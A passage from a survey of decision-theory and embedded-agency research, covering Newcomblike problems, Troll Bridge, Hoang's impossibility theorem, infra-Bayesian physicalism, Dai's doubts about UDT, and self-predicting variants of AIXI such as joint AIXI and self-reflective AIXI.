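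Demski and Garrabrant then describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could do so safely. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a rare random theft, and an employer may see no point in punishing a one-off. Exploration can therefore teach the agent that stealing is a good strategy, although an agent that stole regularly would never get the job.

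Suppose the job pays $100 a night, a theft brings in another $1,000, and the agent steals at random on one night in a thousand. It has already been hired as an honest guard on the nights it steals, so it records $1,100 for those nights and $100 for honest ones. If it then starts stealing routinely, the next interviewer reads the new program and turns it away, and it earns nothing.

The agent's data accurately show what stealing yields when the interviewer's forecast stays the same, which is the quantity CDT computes by intervening. For the same reason, the learning algorithms that Bell and colleagues studied can settle only on taking both boxes.

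The early text also said that forced exploration doesn't show the agent what would happen if it took an action deliberately. Dillon asked why the result should depend on whether the agent really wanted to act. In the guard example, it does because the interviewer responds to what the agent is disposed to do as well as to what it does.

In another case, which Garrabrant gave in 2018, an agent plays matching pennies and wins if its coin matches its opponent's. The opponent knows the probability that the agent will choose heads, but not the choice itself. It plays heads if that probability is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that chooses heads 20% of the time will find that heads always wins and tails always loses. If it therefore switches to heads every time, the opponent switches to tails and the agent always loses. The agent does best by playing each side half the time.

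Exploration also carries a more ordinary risk, since the agent may try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant considered an agent that almost never explores and instead simulates worlds in which its random bits came out differently. It could learn from those worlds safely, but only by assuming that nothing else in its environment learns from them, and a predictor that simulates the agent violates this assumption.

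### Several agent-shaped pieces in one world

In the five-and-ten problem, Emmy has to separate one piece of the world, herself, from the rest so that she can treat the rest as a function of her action. The 2020 text describes Newcomblike problems as the case where the world contains "several approximately you-shaped pieces". A twin is an exact copy of the agent, and a predictor's model of Emmy is a rougher one. In the guard example, the second piece is the interviewer's understanding of the applicant.

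This makes Newcomb's problem a harder version of the difficulty Emmy already has on her own. A natural proposal is that she fully controls exact copies of herself, and her control over other pieces drops sharply as they become less like her. Demski and Garrabrant ask how this would work but have no answer. Yudkowsky had left the same question open in TDT.

The early text inferred that copies would exist from the agent's size, since a world much larger than the agent has room for other agents like her. That is a good reason to expect copies, but the problem doesn't depend on size. In "agent simulates predictor", for example, the predictor is weaker than the agent. In both cases, the agent's decision procedure is a fact about the world, which other things in the world can contain or reason about.

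Predictors cause further trouble if they tell an agent their predictions. Suppose one announces which of two boxes Emmy will open, and is always right. If Emmy does whatever she hears, either announcement would come true, so the predictor can choose her action by choosing what to say. If she always opens the left box, only "left" can come true. If she always does the opposite of what she hears, the predictor must stay silent or be wrong. How Emmy would respond to announcements she never hears therefore helps determine what she does hear. She needs a good policy, and choosing one means considering what the world would be like if she had observed something else. Demski and Garrabrant call this an observation counterfactual, as opposed to an action counterfactual, which is about what would happen if she acted differently.

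### The high/low card game

Their example of an observation counterfactual is a card game that Garrabrant had posted in June 2018. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really believes the card is high with probability h, his expected loss is

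$$h(1-p)^2 + (1-h)p^2$$

which is smallest when p = h, so he does best by being honest. Bob can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she reasons. They play only once, so she has no reputation to protect.

Alice has four policies:

| Alice shows | Her loss with a low card | Her loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Only a high card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
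| Either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Neither card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Under the first three policies, Bob always learns the card, either by seeing it or by inferring it from Alice's choice to hide it. Under the last, he learns nothing and gives a probability of one half, which costs Alice 25 cents.

Suppose Alice looks and finds a low card. If she updates on this, she shows it, because showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs at least 25¢ in the normal case where Bob can't tell what it is. But Bob knows she reasons this way, so she could not have kept a high card secret. If Alice is a UDT agent, she picks the policy with the best average result and keeps the low card hidden. She loses 25¢ that she could have saved, but with a high card she would have lost only 25¢ instead of $1.

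The game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but Bob is a less suspicious opponent because he offers no strange bargain and only reports what he believes. Such cases are harder to accept than Newcomb's problem or Parfit's traveller because, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes, the benefit of being updateless goes to other possible selves. The example shows that an agent using UDT can keep a secret from someone who understands her, which an updating agent can't do, but it doesn't prove that she should care about the average.

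### What an earlier self cannot foresee

UDT can choose well here because Alice knows both possible cards and all four policies before the deal. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An ideal Bayesian agent can do this because its prior covers every possibility from the start. An embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

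If Alice had never heard of jokers and drew one, for example, her policy might have no entry for it. She could add an entry, but she would be using ideas she didn't have when she chose the policy. A reader asked why she couldn't commit to UDT in general and work out its recommendation when the time came. Demski replied that she would still need a specific prior to evaluate everything with, and that a Bayesian prior has to list the possibilities more explicitly than logical induction does.

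At this point Demski and Garrabrant turn from decision theory to world-models. Their subject there is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can predict fairly well without it. If hypothesis h has prior weight π(h) and gives the evidence e a probability of h(e), the agent's own probability for e satisfies

$$P(e) \geq \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

The agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, therefore exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). For a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits over the agent's whole life, even if every hypothesis is false.

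This guarantee covers only predictions, not choices. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever or get the causal structure of its world wrong. The known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability. Its absence is especially a problem for UDT, which has to compare policies that the agent will mostly never carry out. Accurate predictions of what does happen don't determine how those policies would have turned out.

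The same step leads to another topic in "Embedded Agency", trust between an agent and its successors. UDT makes the earlier self do the long search through all policies, even though that self knows less than its successors and may have less computing power.

### What Demski and Garrabrant unified

They divide embedded agency into four subproblems:

- **Decision theory** asks how an agent can choose when the world isn't a function of her action.
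- **Embedded world-models** asks how she can model a world that is larger than she is and contains her.
- **Robust delegation** asks how she can build, or become, a more capable agent that keeps her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** asks how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

"Embedded Agency" claims that its four problems are subproblems of one concept, not separate problems. For the two older lines of work, the best evidence is that both leave the same gap for the agent. In the section on decisions, the gap is a hole that lets a theorist say what each action would lead to. In the section on world-models, AIXI treats its environment as though it had a "slot" for the agent, which is why none of its hypotheses describes a machine that runs AIXI. Removing the gap to repair the hypotheses also removes the function from actions to outcomes.

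The claim is weaker for the rest of the list. For example, the section on world-models includes the problem of an agent whose goal refers to things that its improved model of the world no longer contains. An agent outside the world could also face that problem, and much of what "Embedded Agency" describes under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimize for it.

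"Embedded Agency" also doesn't supply a common formalism. It describes itself as an informal survey, and it uses different mathematics for different topics, such as Löb's theorem in the section on decisions and Bayesian loss bounds in the section on world-models. It doesn't define an embedded agent mathematically, so nobody could use the text to prove that solving one subproblem helps with another. It describes its four topics as largely a "refactoring" of MIRI's earlier agenda, which already included both decision theory and realistic world-models, but it adds an explanation of why the two belong together.

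"Embedded Agency" passes one part of the test Bensinger proposed in 2014, because merging the two problems teaches something important about the originals. It shows critics of AIXI that a better set of hypotheses would leave the agent unable to work out what its actions lead to, and it shows decision theorists that UDT depends on a prior that an agent inside the world may be unable to have. The merged problem is harder than either original because a solution can use neither the hole nor the complete prior. Demski and Garrabrant list logical updatelessness as an open problem, and it belongs to both lines from the start. The problem is how an agent could choose policies in advance, as UDT does, while still working out what its own beliefs imply.

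## 2019 to 2023: Disagreement over whether correct counterfactuals exist

An embedded agent is not given a function from its actions to their outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that its environment is "not of type 'function'" and left open how the agent should compare its options. Over the next five years, some researchers tried to construct such a function, while others questioned whether there is any fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

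### Troll Bridge

An agent can reason about itself without error and still refuse a safe option. Demski presented the standard example in *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a stream. It can wade, which is unpleasant but safe, or use a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The earlier counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths has the same mathematics without the story.

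In the first version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Wade | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and wades if there is a tie. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
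2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It does this only if PA also proves that crossing leads to something better.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for an action that the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. PA can prove this implication itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent wades instead.

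Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing, not to the choice itself. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. It should therefore be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead it is certain that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent in the second version also chooses wrongly. It uses probabilities and gives probability zero to anything that PA refutes. It crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and wades if it gives wading probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The first two rules are a form of Nesov's "playing chicken", which keeps the agent from knowing its own action in advance. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

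Suppose again that PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the first rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to −10, so the agent wades. It doesn't weigh a small risk of an explosion against the payoff of 10 for crossing safely. It would still wade if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001.

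Experience doesn't help such an agent either. A troll who punishes dumb reasons would also punish an agent that crosses as a random experiment. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason with proofs can cross forever if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe.

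Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, in which an evidential agent avoids smoking because it would be a sign of illness. This agent similarly avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of insanity. A reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player judging a move has to ask what would follow from it, without assuming that anyone who makes it has gone mad and will play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise she might avoid a good move just because it looks insane, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

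Proof search and conditioning each supply a function from actions to outcomes, but here both give the wrong value for crossing. Playing chicken was supposed to prevent such errors, but it gives the troll something to punish. Dropping it would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which is much more common. Demski concluded that researchers might need a full account of logical counterfactuals, or might have to accept that some problems of this kind are too hard for any agent.

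### Hoang's impossibility theorem

Hoang showed in 2020 that an agent can have well-defined values for all its actions and still be unable to choose the best one reliably. He divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which acts. The epistemic system is never certain what the decision system will do, so it can condition on every action without dividing zero by zero. It prefers action X if the expected reward R satisfies

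$$E[R \mid X] \geq E[R \mid Y] \quad \text{for every alternative } Y$$

Hoang proved that some problems force every such agent to expect to choose badly by its own standard. The proof uses the game in which a predictor hides a prize in one of n boxes. The probabilities the agent assigns to choosing each box add up to 1, so at least one is 1/n or less, and the predictor puts the prize in the first such box. The epistemic system can make the same calculation, so it knows where the prize is and prefers that box, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/n to the decision system choosing it.

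For example, suppose there are two boxes and the agent thinks it is 70% likely to take the left one. The prize is then in the right box, so the agent thinks it is 70% likely to choose the wrong box. A designer might try to fix this by making the decision system follow the epistemic system's preference. But once the agent knows about that change, it expects to take the right box, so the predictor puts the prize in the left one.

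AIXI's framework rules this game out because the reward for an action can't depend on the probability AIXI assigned to that action. An embedded agent can face the game, because something else in its world can study the agent and set rewards based on the probabilities it assigns to its actions.

Hoang therefore accepts conditioning as the function from actions to outcomes, but denies that any algorithm can always pick the action that scores highest. He leaves open what we should require of a good decision algorithm. The theorem is less damaging to an agent that compares whole policies, as UDT does, because the problem comes from scoring single actions when the scores depend on the policy that produces them. An agent that picks each of the n boxes with probability 1/n wins the prize 1/n of the time, and no other policy does better.

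Hoang also applies conditioning to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. If the agent believes that the predictor knows no more about her than she does, she learns nothing about his estimate from her choice, so she takes both boxes. The answer changes if she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, but believes that the predictor has used extra data to reach an estimate of either 40% or 60%. Taking one box makes the higher estimate more likely, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.52 if she takes one box and 0.48 if she takes both. One-boxing then has an expected value of $520,000, compared with $481,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box even though the predictor is only slightly better informed than she is.

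### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor argued in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) that the search for logical counterfactuals was a mistake. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X. To still believe it could have done Y, the robot has to imagine a world in which A returns Y. That world is contradictory, because A's output is fixed, and anyone who reasons about it for long enough will reach the contradiction. Taylor concludes that no satisfactory account of such worlds is possible.

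Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from X and from Y and choose between them, as Slepnev's proof-searching agent does. The robot has a function from actions to outcomes only while it doesn't know its own choice. Someone with more computing power may already know that the robot will do X, and for them the question of what would happen under Y has no answer.

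Taylor had held this view but moved away from it, because it makes judging whether another agent has chosen well difficult. Two observers who have done different amounts of reasoning may disagree, and no fact settles which of them is right. The view also leaves the robot vulnerable to the five-and-ten problem. Taylor agreed with Demski that Troll Bridge is a problem for the view, since an agent of this kind would probably have to play chicken.

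Her second alternative is policy-dependent source code. If the robot's policy had been to do Y, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B when it looked. Every world the robot considers is then consistent. A proof that A returns X isn't a problem, because it only shows that a robot that does Y isn't running A. Taylor thinks the agent therefore wouldn't need to play chicken. Schwarz had suggested something similar in 2018, when he asked why an agent following FDT doesn't just suppose that she is a different kind of person.

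This approach still uses the missing function, but its input is a whole policy instead of an action. It requires a world model that gives the likely observations for each policy, and Taylor leaves open how an agent would learn one. It also drops the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions, because the code the agent finds depends on what the agent would do after finding it.

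Demski objected in the comments that consistent worlds may be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine that someone built it with code that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible world containing such a machine may differ from the agent's own in many other ways, and going right might yield 100 there. The agent would then go right because of a reward available only in that other world.

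Taylor answered that supposing a perfect optimizer goes right is even stranger, because it would mean that right was the better choice. She found it easier to imagine that the agent isn't a perfect optimizer. She expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in cases like the left and right paths.

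Demski preferred to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent could then hold a belief about B given A even when it is certain that A is false. Demski claimed that such an agent could avoid mistakes in both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. The function would come from the agent's beliefs, but this doesn't explain what would make those beliefs good.

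### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a formal theory that addresses both the critique of AIXI and the puzzles about predictors. The theory describes an agent that considers possible universes as a physicist might and searches each one for places where its own program is running.

The "infra-Bayesian" part replaces the single probability distribution of an ordinary Bayesian agent with a set of distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each policy by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the best such result.

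Kosoy explained on the AXRP podcast why a set of probability distributions can be better than an average of them. Suppose the even-numbered bits in a sequence follow a simple rule, and the odd-numbered ones fit none of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn the rule for the even bits, because its errors on the odd ones distort its beliefs. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state the rule for the even bits and leave the odd ones open. Such partial hypotheses are a response to the realizability problem in "Embedded Agency". Kosoy sees predictors as another case of that problem, because an agent can't fully simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent.

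The "physicalist" part is that each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may not know the result or what the screen will show, but it knows the two will match.

The agent works out what would happen if a program returned 0 by keeping only the distributions in its set that give every other output a probability of zero. Suppose its hypothesis for the five-and-ten problem contains two distributions. In one, its program returns "take $5" and it gets $5. In the other, its program returns "take $10" and it gets $10. The agent evaluates taking $10 by keeping only the second distribution.

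If the agent had a single distribution, nothing would be left unless the agent was already certain to take the $10. Even a distribution that gave each action a probability of one half would fail the test for both. This is why Kosoy holds that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behavior for its counterfactuals to mean anything.

### Finding the agent's program in the universe

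The same method determines which programs a universe is running, a calculation Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform. Roughly, a universe runs a program if changing the program's output would change the physical world. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.7 if a program returns 1 and with probability 0.4 if it returns 0. The probabilities differ by 0.3, so the universe is running the program with a probability of at least 0.3. If the lamp were always on for 1 and always off for 0, the universe would certainly be running it.

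An agent can use this test to work out what a hypothesis predicts it will see. To check whether it will see a red room, it considers its own program receiving a red room as input, then compares a universe where the program responds by raising its left hand to one where it raises its right. If the two universes differ, the universe is running the agent with that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent needs to know its own source code, but it doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis of the kind Bensinger described.

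Leaving out some technicalities, the agent picks its policy π by

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in B_{\pi}}\ E_{\theta}[L]$$

Here B is the set of distributions after the bridge transform, and B with the subscript π contains those in which the agent's program follows the policy π. The loss L depends on which programs are running and what they return. Choosing a policy in this way resembles UDT, except that a UDT agent also chooses for copies that someone has started up with false memories. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel exclude those copies because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn anything.

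This theory supplies the missing function. A simple hypothesis leaves the output of the agent's program completely open and includes a rule that gives the probabilities of physical events for each possible output. Nothing in the definition guarantees that this rule is right. A hypothesis in which taking $10 leads to $0 is also well formed, so the agent has to reject it on the grounds that it is more complicated than the alternatives or conflicts with experience. Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on how much an agent would lose while learning. Kosoy expected the first such bounds to cover agents that can find out which universe they are in through an experiment that loses them almost nothing.

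### What the theory claims to solve

Several of the claimed benefits answer the critique of AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses describe its observations, so a rule that the laws of physics change when every pixel of its camera goes black takes only a little extra code. Throwing a towel over the camera could therefore make AIXI unsure of physics. In a physicalist hypothesis, the camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, so a law that singled it out would also be complicated.

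A physicalist agent also doesn't take its own existence for granted, so it can favor theories that explain its origin. It can care about things it never observes. For example, an agent that wants diamonds would want the universe to run computations that represent a world with many diamonds. There is no physicalist version of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and has no source code to look for. Later work on versions of AIXI that predict their own actions took a different approach.

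Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as FDT recommends in problems with predictors. The theory also implies an answer to Dai's 1997 puzzle about copies, because in it the number of copies that have seen exactly the same things has no meaning. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy of an AI or two. If there is no answer, heads in Dai's experiment shouldn't get a higher probability just because it produces two people in identical rooms.

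The theory has the odd consequence that an agent can only want programs to run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might show that it is. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, if it wanted a program not to run, it would have to assume the program was running no matter what it did.

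Under this principle, a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can only benefit from extra copies of itself. An agent that cares about others can't regard a miserable life as worse than no life. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that people seem to have preferences that the principle forbids. They thought the most likely explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the formalism might be wrong.

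*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, given some reasonable extra assumptions. If so, giving up physicalism would not be enough to avoid it. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) instead changes the bridge transform. Roughly, the new transform starts from the possibilities in which as few programs are running as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a simpler change of this kind in 2021, but expected it to spoil the agent's ability to learn.

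### Dai's reassessment

In September 2023 Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles. It had instead presented FDT as a clear advance. He then conceded that this was probably unfair, since he hadn't objected when MIRI sent him drafts. In the early days UDT seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open. He listed seven:

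- **Selfish preferences.** UDT assumes that an agent has no special concern for the copy or the branch that it happens to be. People do seem to have such concerns, and an agent that has them will want to change them.
- **Commitment races.** If agents can predict one another, each may rush to commit itself before it has thought about the others, because the others must then adapt. Logical updatelessness might help, but the obvious way of formalizing it has problems.
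- **Anthropic reasoning.** UDT turns disputes about the probability of being a particular copy into differences in preference. Dai asks whether that is correct, and where the preferences would come from.
- **Mixed populations.** The early objection to TDT also applies to UDT, since a few unrecognized CDT agents do better than the rest in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.
- **Game theory.** Interactions between UDT agents are generally more confusing than anything that CDT agents have to deal with.
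- **Human beings.** UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, and people can't. It is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are connected with other people's.
- **Conditionals and counterfactuals.** Nobody has settled how to define what follows from a possible output, or shown that any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

Kosoy replied that all seven problems reduce to understanding the monotonicity principle and completing an unpublished theory of bargaining. In that theory, each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it thinks possible and gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can secure what its members want. In the mixed-population problem, three identical agents would all cooperate. If one lowered its demands much more slowly than the other two, it could defect while they cooperated. A CDT agent could therefore adopt Kosoy's theory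 without losing its advantage. But if all three lowered their demands at very different speeds, they might all defect. Kosoy withdrew some of her first claims during the exchange and agreed that the problems were still open, but she thought that progress on her theory supported the intuition behind UDT.

Dai was not persuaded. The outcome of the bargaining depends on the agents' priors. Kosoy thought the choice of prior had to be subjective, but Dai would find it unsatisfying if the choice were arbitrary. In his experience, new problems usually appear when an approach to a philosophical question seems close to a solution. He still considered most of the seven problems "wide open" and was reluctant to lower his probability that UDT had been a wrong turn.

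## 2023 to 2026: Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

Researchers in Hutter's field approached the problem by modifying AIXI to assign probabilities to its own actions as well as its percepts, so that it could evaluate an action by conditioning on it. Hutter co-authored much of this work, which brought the dispute over whether to condition on an action or treat it as an intervention into a theory of how agents learn.

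### Actions and percepts in one distribution

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes part of the way. It has AIXI's usual mixture of environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might be running. AIXI searches the whole tree of its future actions. Self-AIXI compares only its next actions and uses ζ to predict what it will do afterwards:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\; Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$$

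Here h is the history so far, and Q is the expected reward from taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The agent's actions give it evidence about its policy but never about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues therefore still class the agent as separate from its environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that one way of defining Q makes the agent a kind of causal decision theorist.

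Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyzed in 2025, has a single distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Up to constant factors, the first line below is AIXI's mixture and the second is the joint one:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_{1:t})\,=\,e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_{q\,:\;U(q)\text{ begins with }a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

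The second line is Solomonoff's original distribution, whose programs take no input and so print the agent's actions themselves. The effect on the agent's predictions is easiest to see when each mixture is written as a weighted average of hypotheses ν:

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\;\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

$$\text{Joint AIXI:}\quad \xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h\,a_t)\;\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

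In joint AIXI, the weights depend on the action being evaluated. In the Newcomb example where the prior probability of a full box is one half, AIXI keeps that probability when it evaluates taking one box, so its expected payoff is $500,000. Joint AIXI raises the probability to 0.99, which gives an expected payoff of $990,000. It then plans ahead using the action-evidential theory that Everitt and colleagues defined in 2015.

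Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that lies between AIXI and joint AIXI. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by conditioning on actions, then reweights these environments only by how well they predict percepts. Its components include both AIXI's causal predictions and joint AIXI's evidential ones, so it gives some weight to each decision theory and updates those weights by a causal standard.

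### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

The usual guarantee for Solomonoff's distribution requires the true history to come from one of the distribution's hypotheses. Joint AIXI's decision rule is harder to compute than any of those hypotheses, so none of them describes the agent's own behavior. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the agent's actions, and they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses those actions.

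Their example is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. A person would notice this within a few turns. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint distribution's probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so its probability for the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture includes a program that copies the action as the reward. If that program is 20 bits long, AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below about one in a million.

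This failure comes from programs that stop printing, which make the joint distribution's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. In the copying example, the missing probability must therefore have gone to the history ending rather than to the wrong reward. They doubt that rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

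So Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure to learn, but only for actions that joint AIXI might never choose. They do not know whether it would behave well in ordinary environments when it picks its own actions. The theorems also don't cover the anvil problem or reward tampering. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to treat actions as inputs. They are not convinced that Orseau and Ring's most embedded model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They think much more highly of an approach that MIRI researchers developed in 2015, which includes the agent among its own hypotheses.

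### Reflective oracles

That approach gives the hypotheses and the agent access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M prints 1 greater than p?" Unlike an ordinary halting oracle, it also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

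Letting a machine query an oracle about its own output seems to invite paradox. The machine could ask whether its probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then print 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes, so any fixed answer would be wrong. Dai imagined such a contrary AI in 2006. The oracle can avoid the paradox by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it flips a fair coin here, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as false. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once.

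To choose between two actions, an agent asks the oracle whether a certain machine is more likely than not to print 1. The machine is built so that this is true exactly when the first action has the higher expected reward. If the actions tie, the oracle may give either answer. Since the agent needs only questions of this kind to choose, it is itself a machine with access to the oracle, and a world containing it is one of its hypotheses. This restores realizability, and the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the actual history.

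Such an agent is not computable, but a program that keeps revising its guesses can approximate one in the limit. Agents that reason about each other must also all consult the same oracle, which is a more awkward requirement. Their predictions then agree because the oracle's answers are already consistent with each other. Meulemans and colleagues list this reliance on a shared oracle as a limitation of their own theory too.

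### Wyeth's agent and its future choices

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combined a reflective oracle with the joint distribution. The agent, called self-reflective AIXI, picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\; E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,\,a\Big]$$

where ξ is now a mixture over machines that can consult the oracle, and γ discounts later rewards. Like Self-AIXI, this agent decides one step at a time and predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

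Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a mixture that keeps beliefs about policy and environment separate gives every history the same probability as a joint mixture, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

These versions of AIXI predict their later actions because an agent may lose control of them. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated AIXI's failure to account for its own hardware with a box of ten prizes. An agent can crack the box with a long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computer. Wyeth thinks this is a poor example because a practical version of AIXI that controlled its own computations could learn that heavy ones are followed by ruined prizes. AIXI would have more trouble if overheating changed its decisions.

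A cleaning robot at a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its memory, is a simpler case. Suppose a visit to one room is worth 10 if the robot works properly and −100 if it malfunctions, and it has malfunctioned on three visits out of ten. AIXI plans to act correctly once inside, so it values another visit at 10 and goes back. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its behavior from the record and values the visit at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23. This addresses a problem that critics of AIXI had raised in 2014, damage to the part of the machine that chooses its actions.

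The agent copes less well with a fault that always swaps two of its actions. It selects the action whose results it wants, but the hardware carries out the other one. Wyeth accepts this, arguing that a decision theory should tell an agent which action it wants to take if it has control.

An agent that merely predicts its later choices may also distrust itself for no good reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to a colleague, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Reaching the island is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying put 0. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance it will choose to sink, it values jumping in at −12, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

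Wyeth offered a theorem to show when this doesn't happen. If the agent is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule, deciding one step at a time should earn almost as much as optimal planning. But according to a later edit to the post, the theorem is broken and probably isn't true as stated, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

In the island example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will follow its rule and stay put, and that nearly all of the remaining 0.1% goes to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. Conditioning on jumping rules out the hypothesis that it stays put, so nearly all the probability shifts to drowning. The agent therefore stays put, as it expected to. Its confidence in its own rule was justified but didn't help. If the agent instead predicts its own policy perfectly, even in situations it never reaches, one-step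 choice does match optimal planning. But ordinary learning only corrects its predictions about situations it does reach.

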